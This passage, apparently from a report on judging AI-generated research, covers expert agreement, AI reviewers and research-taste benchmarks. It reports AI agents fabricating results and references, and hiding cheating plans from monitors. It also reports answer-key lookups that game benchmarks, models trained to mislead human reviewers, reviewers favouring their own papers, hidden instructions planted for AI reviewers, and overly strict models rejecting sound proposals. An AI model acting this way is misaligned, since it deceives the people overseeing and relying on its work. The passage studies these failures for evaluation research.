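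Developers can also make their own monitors less effective. If they penalise a model in training whenever a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway. Rogero describes an alternative called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the score is acceptable. The model then learns to treat exploiting scores as following instructions rather than defying them, and developers can still see where the scoring is weak. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and it has known gaps, so the people who developed it recommend using it alongside other defences.

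## How far experts agree, and how they can be misled

Agents can game a count, which is a reason to use expert review instead. But an expert's verdict is more useful if another expert would have reached it too. In the NeurIPS experiments, two committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of papers. Agreement can be much worse when experts judge AI-written research quickly.

The most detailed measurements come from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weak ones. The correct answers had to come from experts, so the team first had to measure how far experts agree.

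### Building TASTE

The team started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for Anthropic's four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and inferred a question that might have prompted it. The team removed questions that were vague or revealed the original idea, added some of its own, and ended up with 45. Opus then wrote 80 proposals for each question. Automated graders and an AI agent cut each set of 80 to three, favouring proposals that resembled the human-written ones, and Opus polished the remaining 135 into texts of about 250 words.

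Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). For each question, four of them read the proposals alone and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores. The two pairs did not confer, so one could serve as a check on the other.

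Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking two proposals that one researcher had given different scores and checking whether researchers in the other pair preferred the same one. Guessing would produce agreement half the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
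| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline result is that agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% after it, but the first figure covers all judgements and the second only confident ones. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Among confident judgements, agreement rose from 59% (70 comparisons) to 68% (58 comparisons, 30 of them from one researcher), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

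Some evidence suggests that agreement improves when researchers talk, but not when their scores are averaged. When the team averaged a confident researcher's original scores with the partner's, agreement was 57%, no better than before, though this test used only 44 comparisons.

Claude Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements from the researchers' recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% the text confused both, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can clear up mistakes like these. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about how a technique would work or how future AI would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, practicality and novelty differently. In one such case, a researcher liked a proposal as a simple first step, the partner thought it lacked novelty, and they agreed to disagree.

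### What the filter leaves out

Agreement of 68% is a weak basis for a benchmark's correct answers, so the team kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. The two proposals could come from different questions, which made many more pairs available. This produced 166 pairs, but a few proposals appeared in many of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92.

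The team estimates that other researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. Often nobody in the other discussion pair had read both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal separately and compared the two. In a shorter account of the work, Baig and colleagues give a more conventional figure of 83%, based on only the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both.

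The rise to 77% does not mean that the experts became better judges, because removing difficult pairs can raise agreement on its own. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of proposals, agreeing 90% of the time on 20 obvious pairs and 50% of the time on the other 80. Their overall agreement is 58%. Removing the 80 difficult pairs raises it to 90% without any expert changing a judgment.

TASTE's filter has much the same effect. Four researchers each compared three proposals per question on 45 questions, which allows 540 pairwise judgements. Only 19 of them passed the filter. It removed most of the close calls, where a laboratory choosing between projects would most want advice.

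Some disputed pairs remain after filtering because the filter is based only on one researcher's certainty. In 16 of the 92 proposal pairs, the researchers in the other discussion pair mostly preferred the other proposal. The 77% agreement figure may also be slightly too high, since the team tested its filtering rules by their effect on agreement in the same data. Four proposals appear ten times each, and agreement is about 70% on the 52 pairs without them. One researcher supplied about 40% of the correct answers.

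Filtering still makes sense for a benchmark, because marking a model wrong on a question experts disagree on would be unfair. But the 77% comes from experts judging fairly clear-cut choices, so it doesn't measure how reliable an expert is when judging whatever an agent hands in.

### The models' scores

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score within about ten points of 50%, and if 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable's first place is therefore weak evidence of judgement. Its improvement with more reasoning effort is more encouraging. Its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored one proposal at a time.

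Some of the models' errors were systematic. The models were told to judge a proposal's quality and not how well it answered the question, but they still favored proposals that answered it well. Fable scored 69% on pairs from different questions and 31% on pairs from the same question. When the team hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on the 18 same-question pairs.

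The models could also identify a quality that experts valued without basing their own choices on it. Claude Opus 4.8's ratings of which proposal was more novel correlated at 0.51 with the experts' choices but at −0.04 with its own choices. The reviewing subagent in the shadow evaluations had a similar weakness.

Critics objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could discuss their judgements and the models could not. The authors accepted that human agreement became clearly better than chance only after discussion. They replied that a capable reasoning model should benefit more from extra thinking time than from a scripted imitation of a conversation, so they varied the models' reasoning effort instead. They also conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

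Before discussion, researchers who were confident and saw a gap of at least two points agreed on only 59% of comparisons between proposals from different questions. This figure isn't directly comparable to Fable's 60% because it comes from a different set of pairs, but it gives little reason to think that a lone expert working at the same speed would have beaten Fable.

The speed of the reviews is itself a problem. Each researcher had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. Critics doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. They thought the models had also worked too quickly, and without the web searches needed to check earlier research. The authors stress that the discussion was limited to two people talking for less than an hour. They also write that reviewers in a related exercise would have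 needed both more time and a discussion to give good feedback.

Models released after Fable did no better. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Perhaps research judgement is not improving along with coding and mathematics. Or 92 answers, many from the same person, may be too few and noisy to reveal an improvement.

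### Two experts and 21 research plans

Agreement was no better in a small medical study. Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked six AI models to plan a study that would use public genetic data to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. Each model worked with and without a package of "skills", which are reusable instructions and tools for medical research. Two experts scored the 21 plans from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used the package.

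The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the plans, as opposed to differences between the people scoring them. A simple version for two raters is:

ICC = (B − W) / (B + W)

B measures how much the plans' average scores differ, and W measures how much the two raters differ over the same plan. If the raters give three plans 3 and 3, 5 and 5, and 7 and 7, then W is 0 and the ICC is 1. If they give 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 5 and 6, every plan averages 5.5, so B is 0 and the ICC is −1, although the raters are never more than a point apart. Scores unrelated to the plans would give an ICC of about 0. In the version used in the study, one expert being stricter throughout also counts as disagreement.

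For overall quality, the experts' ICC was −0.15. With only 21 plans, a true value of 0 or a little more could easily produce that result, so it doesn't show that the experts were worse than chance. Their scores differed by an average of 0.67 points, a small gap on a seven-point scale. But the plans differed even less, so knowing which plans one expert preferred didn't help predict the other's preferences. Yao and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including a poor scoring form, too little training for the experts and real ambiguity about what makes a good plan.

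This much noise makes it hard to learn anything from the scores. Plans written with the skill package averaged 5.50 and the others 5.11, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.90. The researchers, who work for the company behind the package, treat the result as a reason for a larger study rather than proof that the package helps.

Noisy judgement can also make unequal things look equal, because almost any comparison will end in a near tie if reviewers' preferences are close to random. In a side experiment for TASTE, reviewers compared AI-written proposals with rephrased human ones, and each side won about half the time. This is weak evidence that AI matches human researchers, because the reviewers agreed with one another only about half the time and also saw no difference between proposals from the team's elaborate system and those from Opus working without it.

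### Misleading a reviewer with true statements

When two people review the same work, any disagreement between them is visible. It is harder to notice when a paper misleads both of them in the same way, which can happen even if nothing in the paper is false.

Good presentation can mislead reviewers. In the medical study, the skill package raised non-specialists' scores for plans from the model Kimi K2.6 by 1.68 points but did not change the experts' scores. Yao and colleagues think the package made the plans more readable and better organised but did not fix the problems that experts cared about, such as weak validation. There were only three Kimi plans, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that reviewers are easier to impress when they are working outside their own field, as the TASTE researchers sometimes were.

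Confident framing can mislead reviewers by emphasising some true results over others. If a method beats its rival on four benchmarks and loses on two, a paper can report the wins in its abstract and the losses only in an appendix. A reviewer who reads only the main text will think better of the method than the results justify.

Extra material can hide a flaw too. Suppose one claim in a paper is badly wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 20 claims chosen at random. If the paper makes 40 claims, the reviewer has a 50% chance of checking the flawed one. If an agent adds 360 correct but minor claims, the chance falls to 5%. Writing them would take a person months, but an agent can do it with little effort. A reviewer tired by the extra material will probably check fewer than 20 claims and rely more on whether the paper looks careful.

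A blind trial gives some idea of how far a proposal can get by looking good. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an AI system, picked the best two, made small edits and entered them in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship. Nobody noticed that an AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74, and the other came last. Baig and colleagues attribute the better result partly to reviewers having little time and partly to the proposal being reasonably good. The last place shows that looking like a normal proposal was not enough. It also suggests that experts' tastes differ, since three people who work on this problem had chosen that proposal from the 40.

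Nobody designed those proposals to fool anyone, but training is more worrying because it can reward a model for every reviewer it persuades. The 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* made this concern well known. Jiaxin Wen, who later led the April weak-to-strong study, and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to approve. They then gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems.

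The experiment now looks less solid. In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code and reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They did not dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The later work on OpenAI's o3, which sided more with its grader as training went on, is better evidence of that incentive, although the grader was automatic. The size of the effect on human reviewers is therefore uncertain, and the 2024 figures are not a sound basis for estimating how often experts would accept bad research today.

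### What better judgement costs

More time for each piece of work would help with several of these problems, but it is expensive. The agents in Anthropic's August study produced 1,601 methods. If one expert spent two hours on each at $150 an hour, the rate the study paid its human researchers, the bill would be:

1,601 × 2 × $150 = $480,300

That is 3,202 hours, or 80 weeks of full-time work for one person. Five agents working for the full 48 hours on each of ten failures, at $4 an hour each, would cost $9,600 in model fees. Reading the methods would therefore cost about 50 times as much as producing them. If experts worked at the pace of the TASTE researchers and spent ten minutes on each method, the reading would cost about $40,000, but most of their judgements might agree no better than chance.

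Adding reviewers improves accuracy only modestly. If one of two proposals is better and each reviewer independently picks it 62% of the time, two reviewers would agree about 53% of the time, as the TASTE researchers did before discussion. A majority of three would pick the better proposal 68% of the time, and a majority of five 72%. For the August study, three readers per method would cost $1.44 million and five would cost $2.4 million. The gains would be smaller if reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. The ten TASTE researchers came from one fellowship and one research centre, so they may well share some tastes that a vote would not cancel out.

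Two readers who each spend two hours on a method and then discuss it for an hour would also cost $1.44 million. It isn't clear whether this is better value than a third reader. Discussion lets one reader point out what the other has misread, which a vote does not. But the more persuasive reader may talk the other out of a correct judgement, and the fall in agreement among the less confident TASTE researchers is consistent with that.

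Asking reviewers how confident they are costs almost nothing, but discarding the verdicts they are unsure about is expensive. The TASTE researchers' scores gave 328 comparisons between proposals for the same question before discussion, and only 58 with strong confidence after it. At $150 an hour, the 90 hours they spent reading and talking would cost $13,500, or nearly $150 for each of the 92 pairs that were kept. Benchmark designers can discard unclear cases, but a laboratory that has to decide whether to rely on a particular result can't. The confidence ratings do at least show the laboratory which results need a longer look.

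Choosing and preparing reviewers more carefully may be the easiest way to improve expert review. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow area, because many disagreements came from different expectations about how techniques behave. Yao and colleagues recommend training reviewers on worked examples and scoring factual correctness, choice of methods and scientific plausibility separately, so that a plan doesn't score well on correctness just because it is well organised. But fewer people are qualified to review a narrower area, and they would have to read everything agents produce in it.

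## Whether AI reviewers can stand in for experts

An AI reviewer could cheaply read everything that agents produce. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set swarms of coding agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks the swarms had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers expect a full review to take months. In Maier's (2026) *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, agents ran their own journal and produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. At that price, reviewing each of the 1,601 methods in the August study once would cost about $60, while paying an expert to spend two hours on each would cost $480,300.

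If an AI reviewer agreed with experts as closely as they agree with one another, judging research would be about as cheap and repeatable as computing a benchmark score. Some developers already rely on AI reviewers. Google's ScientistTwo, which appeared in September 2026, takes a research problem from a human expert and carries out the whole project, including writing the paper. Its papers score higher than human papers accepted at three leading conferences, but Torres (2026), in *No. 027* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, points out that the main evaluation is "AI reviewing AI".

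### A correlation of 0.42

Much of the case for AI review rests on how closely scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the tool whose lenient verdicts both agents cited in the shadow evaluations, correlate with human reviewers' scores. Its developers, Jiang and Ng, describe it in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. The tool reads a paper, searches for related work and scores the paper on seven qualities, such as originality and whether the evidence supports the claims. Jiang and Ng combined the seven scores into one using a formula fitted to human scores on 150 submissions to ICLR 2025, then tested it on another 147. The tool's scores correlated with one human reviewer's at 0.42, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at 0.41. Jiang and Ng think the tool is approaching human-level performance, and they hope such tools can speed up automated research by providing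 a metric.

With 147 papers, the true correlation could easily lie anywhere between about 0.28 and 0.54, so the tool might be somewhat better than a human reviewer or a good deal worse. But even a precise figure wouldn't show that it tracks quality. Suppose each human score has three independent parts:

score = soundness + polish + personal opinion

If soundness and polish each account for 20.5% of the variation in reviewers' scores, and personal opinion accounts for the other 59%, two reviewers share only the first two parts. Their scores therefore correlate at 0.205 + 0.205, or 0.41. An AI reviewer that measured only polish, and measured it perfectly, would correlate with a human reviewer's scores at the square root of 0.205, or 0.45. It would agree with people more than they agree with each other, even though it ignores soundness, because its scores include no personal opinion.

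The Stanford tool surely responds to more than polish, but nobody knows how much more, and the correlation can't show it. *Review Arcade* (2026) also found that AI scores correlated with human scores about as well as human scores did with each other, and warned that a score may be right for the wrong reasons.

This matters more when agents write the papers, because an agent can write a polished paper about an experiment that failed. Among human authors, polish is probably a fair sign of care, since people who write carefully often run careful experiments too.

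AI reviewers also seem to share mistakes, and averaging their scores wouldn't remove them. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested reviewing agents built on GPT-5.1 and Claude. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. They were also much higher, averaging 7.3 and 6.1 against 4.3 for human reviewers. The Stanford tool's higher correlation with human scores may come partly from fitting its formula to such scores.

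### ResearchArena

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (May 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested AI review on papers that agents had written. They gave three coding agents, Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (Kimi K2.5), only a topic and short guidelines. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, 117 in total, at about $9 per paper.

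The Stanford tool first graded the manuscripts alone. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the human researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand, looking for three kinds of failure:

- Fabricated results: the paper's numbers or experimental settings contradict the files, or its references are false.
- Underpowered experiments: the evidence is too thin, such as one small dataset or a single run of a process that varies by chance.
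- A mismatch between plan and execution: the agent planned a comparison and never ran it, for example.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the manuscript alone (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.59 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Numbers and settings both contradict the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Numbers, settings or both contradict the files | 72% | 13% | 100% |
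| False references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Mismatch between plan and execution | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Judged on the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers looked slightly better than the average human submission to ICLR 2025, which scored 5.42. However, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

The headline fabrication rates, from 5% to 77%, include only papers in which both the numbers and the settings were wrong. The fuller breakdown on the project's web page, *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, implies that every one of Kimi Code's papers contradicted its own files in some way. Codex had far fewer of these problems, partly because it often presented its work as a small pilot study, but that approach also left many of its papers with too little evidence.

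The drop in scores is weaker evidence than the fabrications because different reviewers graded the manuscripts and the full files, and the reviewers varied greatly in strictness. Given the same papers and files, Codex gave an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 3.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. These differences are larger than the drops in the table, so we can't tell how much of each drop came from seeing the code. Claude Code and Codex also each gave their highest average score to their own papers.

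Access to the code helped only reviewers that examined it properly. Codex flagged the most fabricated results, followed by Claude Code, and the researchers confirmed most of these cases by hand. Kimi Code's checks were the most superficial, and it sometimes raised false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the Stanford tool on 100 accepted and 100 rejected ICLR papers. The accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. Given the spread of the scores, the tool would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Jiang and Ng, who developed the tool, had reported 75% in their own test. Human reviewers have an advantage because their scores helped decide which papers the conference accepted, but that doesn't explain why the tool did so much worse than in Jiang and Ng's test.

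### Judging ideas before the experiments

An AI reviewer could save the most money by rejecting bad projects before anyone runs them. There are no logs to check at that stage, so the reviewer has to rely on judgement.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the survey in which 6,749 scientists favoured ideas like their own, also tested AI judges. The scientists gave 25,139 sets of ratings, scoring AI-written hypotheses based on their own papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. Three AI systems then rated hypotheses on the same scales. No system's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any scale.

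This result may be less damning than it sounds, because only one scientist rated each set of hypotheses and nobody knows how well two scientists would have agreed. If their agreement were 0.41, as it was for the ICLR reviewers, the best AI judge's agreement with the scientists would not be much lower.

The judges' pattern of errors is more worrying. Scientists gave weak ideas harsh ratings, while the AI judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, and telling them to use extreme scores barely helped. The AI judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the scientists' hypotheses 4.36. The scientists' ratings did not support that preference. A laboratory that used such a judge to compare its agents with people would probably overrate the agents.

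Training on expert ratings helped. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would prefer. The biology version predicted preferences on novelty correctly 69% of the time. They compare this with 61% agreement between independent reviewers of conference papers, but predicting one scientist's preference is a different task. The model also reproduces current taste, including any preference for familiar ideas, and Bao and colleagues expect it to need updating as fields change.

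In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether a proposed experiment could properly test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 ICLR submissions that reviewers had agreed were clearly sound or clearly unsound, and removed the results to leave only the proposals. Twelve models then judged the proposals and, with ordinary instructions, approved 92% of the sound ones and 74% of the unsound ones.

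Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The models now approved only 20% of the unsound proposals but also only 36% of the sound ones. GPT-5.4, which had been the most accurate model under ordinary instructions, rejected every proposal.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposals, half of them sound. Under the ordinary instructions, the average model would approve about 46 sound proposals and 37 unsound ones, so 55% of the approved projects would be sound, hardly better than the 50% from approving everything. Under the strict instructions, it would approve 18 sound proposals and 10 unsound ones. That raises the proportion to 64%, but the model would reject 32 of the 50 sound proposals. Real proposals would be harder to judge because they include borderline cases, which the benchmark leaves out.

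The original reviewers had seen the full papers, so their labels might reflect results that the models couldn't see. To check this, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Newer models might do better, although models released after Claude Fable 5 did not beat its score on TASTE.

The models did notice gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. An AI reviewer can reject an obviously broken plan, but its approval is little reason to fund a project.

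### The 936-agent study

Checking finished work against its code gave much better results in a study by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, released on November 19, 2026. For 12 weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms. They wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and posted the code and data so others could rerun them. The agents checked one another's main findings against the saved files. Maier reports that they reproduced every claim they tested.

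Agents at one laboratory founded the journal with the four-cent reviews, and its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation.

When the referees stopped working during an outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions itself and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and withdrew it because benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. With the leak closed, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

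The text-only reviews were still useful for finding things to test. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. These tests overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees found real problems but were poor at judging which ones mattered, much like the reviewing subagent in the shadow evaluations.

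Agents were also poor at interpreting correct numbers. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, agents treated this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents mistook errors from an overloaded service for a scientific finding.

Few of the studies contained new ideas. The researchers compared 125 agent studies on continual learning, in which a model learns new tasks without losing old skills, with 166 human papers on the subject. Only 20% of the agent studies introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 90% of the human papers. Only 11% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. All the human papers had been good enough for major conferences, whereas the agent studies had faced no comparable selection. This exaggerates the difference, but the gap is still very large.

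Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was also more rigorous than people's. That claim is less certain because it comes from two Gemini models that compared 202 agent studies with 202 human preprints by reading the text, and all 21 text-only judging setups that the same project tried failed a simple check with scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

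### Fooling an AI reviewer

Authors can raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the research. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers in response to an AI review, with no new experiments, scores rose by 0.45 points on average. In *Review Arcade*, superficial rewriting raised the overall score of 36% of papers. The 0.45-point rise is larger than the 0.25 points that separated accepted from rejected papers when the Stanford tool graded them, though the two studies used different AI reviewers.

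Rewriting a paper this way breaks no current conference rule. Hiding instructions to an AI reviewer in a paper usually does break the rules, and conferences reject such papers when they find them. In *No. 036*, Torres (2026) mentions cases where authors hid the instructions in published figures. A laboratory can scan its agents' papers for hidden instructions, but it can't remove persuasive writing that way.

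An agent with unlimited reviews could find such rewrites by keeping whichever changes raise the score. But rewriting a paper doesn't change the experiment's logs, so a reviewer that checks the paper against them is harder to persuade, as long as the agent can't alter the logs.

### What laboratories can delegate now

Laboratories can already use AI reviewers to look for possible faults. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists rated 60% of the criticisms from a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned.

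The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, so the AI reviewers may have benefited from having to choose their best points. They also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, often because they didn't know a specialist field's methods or lost track of a long paper. Using several AI reviewers adds less than one might expect, because pairs of them overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of people.

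Checks with a definite answer are the safest to give to AI reviewers. With access to the files, an AI reviewer can compare reported numbers with the logs, confirm that references exist, check that the code does what the paper describes and look for leaked test answers. Laboratories should first test the reviewer on papers with known faults, since Kimi Code had the same files as Codex and found much less.

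AI scores may also be good enough for comparing whole systems. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI judge's average scores for each system matched experts' preferences better than its scores for individual scientific reports did. Even these averages can mislead if the judge gives one system higher scores because of its writing style.

Experts still need to decide whether an idea is new, which faults are fatal, what a null result means and whether to accept the paper. Automated checks could greatly reduce how much they have to read. In ResearchArena, 72 of the 117 papers contained numbers or settings that contradicted their own files. Returning those papers to the agents would have left experts with 45 to read. However, people found these contradictions by hand, and an AI reviewer would probably miss some.

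## Where counts and experts reach different verdicts

In 2026, two tests of research taste gave very different results for the same AI model. On TASTE, Claude Opus 5 picked the research proposal that an expert preferred 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. On TasteVal, released in October, the same model planned experiments about as efficiently as the best human experts, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 was more than twice as efficient. TASTE takes its correct answers from experts' opinions, while TasteVal counts what happens when someone runs the experiments. The experts or the count could be wrong, or the tests could be measuring different things.

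### How TasteVal works

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) test how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, but not how well it picks problems. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. They keep the details secret so that solutions can't leak into training data. In one example that they wrote but didn't use, the model gets about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose the 500 million that will best teach a small model to predict new text.

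The model being tested never writes code, which separates taste from programming skill. It describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 carries it out on one graphics processor and reports the results. The model can use up to 40 hours of processor time and 120 hours overall. It receives its score on one dataset, but its final result comes from a hidden test set. AI monitors reject any description so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself.

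The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. After 4 to 16 hours of paid reading on the subject, they directed the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task. The best attempt became the baseline, which is a demanding standard because each model's figure is an average of six runs per task.

The main count is the compute multiplier:

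compute multiplier = expert's processor time / model's processor time, for the same score

Suppose an expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 17.4 hours. The multiplier is 40/17.4, or 2.3, which is the overall figure for Opus 5.5. If the model takes 40 hours to reach a score that the expert reached in 20, its multiplier is 0.5. The newest models often pass the experts' best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them with Opus 5 and convert the result.

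These figures are rough because they come from only eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is probably more efficient than the experts, but perhaps only slightly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, and both intervals include 1. The models' advantage in price is much clearer. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, including the coding agent and the processor, while an expert's cost $9,123.

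### Fast and slow progress in the same runs

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a "performance multiplier", which compares final scores regardless of how long they took to reach. It has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. At these rates, the compute multiplier would grow 16-fold in a year and the performance multiplier 1.8-fold. Opus 5.5's final results were only 14% better than the experts'.

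Both counts can be right, because gains usually become harder to find as a project goes on. Suppose an expert's score rises by 0.1 whenever processor time doubles, from 0.8 after 10 hours to 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1, while one that is always 0.2 ahead reaches 1.0 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.2. The stronger model has twice the compute multiplier, 4 instead of 2, but its final score is only 9% higher.

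A laboratory that is short of processors should care about the compute multiplier, while one that wants the best possible result should care more about the final score. Someone therefore has to decide which measure matters before counts can show how fast research taste is improving.

### Taste or metric optimisation?

A sceptic could say that TasteVal measures metric optimisation rather than taste. Every task has a quick, reliable score, which real research problems seldom have. When Claude Fable 5.0 labelled 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, it also found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that progress on the benchmark has come mostly from "shallow and moderate optimization".

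But the experts didn't invent anything under these conditions either. Of their submissions, 20% followed an existing recipe, 72% combined existing components and 8% changed one substantially. The lack of inventions may therefore reflect what anyone can do with one processor in 40 hours, and it doesn't show that the experts had taste that the models lacked.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the objection by hiding the score on four of the tasks. The models were told that a hidden score existed but not how it worked, so they had to build their own measures of progress. Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The comparison also favors the experts, who could see the score and might have been slower without it. Still, a visible score probably explains much of the models' success.

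The experts were also better at deciding whether a gain was real. The strongest first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. Checking for chance variation is part of interpreting results, which TasteVal is meant to measure, but a model can apparently neglect it and still get a high compute multiplier.

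### Different abilities

On TASTE, a model has to judge which of two proposals is better without running anything. On TasteVal, someone else has chosen the problem and the model can try another idea after a bad one, so a model that learns quickly from experiments could do well even if its first guesses were poor. Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar in the shadow evaluations, where agents completed all the engineering but made little progress on the research question.

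In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared two of these abilities using the same proposals. They gave 19 models summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, and asked them to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's published papers, without knowing which were which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach us more about an important question.

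The results of this test, called SnyderBench, depended on whether graders were judging study designs or research questions. GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but from January 2026 nearly all new frontier models produced designs that usually won. Their questions still mostly lost. Snyder's papers were finished and already widely cited, so they are a hard standard for a new proposal. But it seems current models can be much better at planning a study than at finding one worth doing.

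In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) studied how well agents choose among their own ideas. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, working once as a single researcher and once as a team. For each paper, they proposed five small experiments, forecast the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they seemed. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

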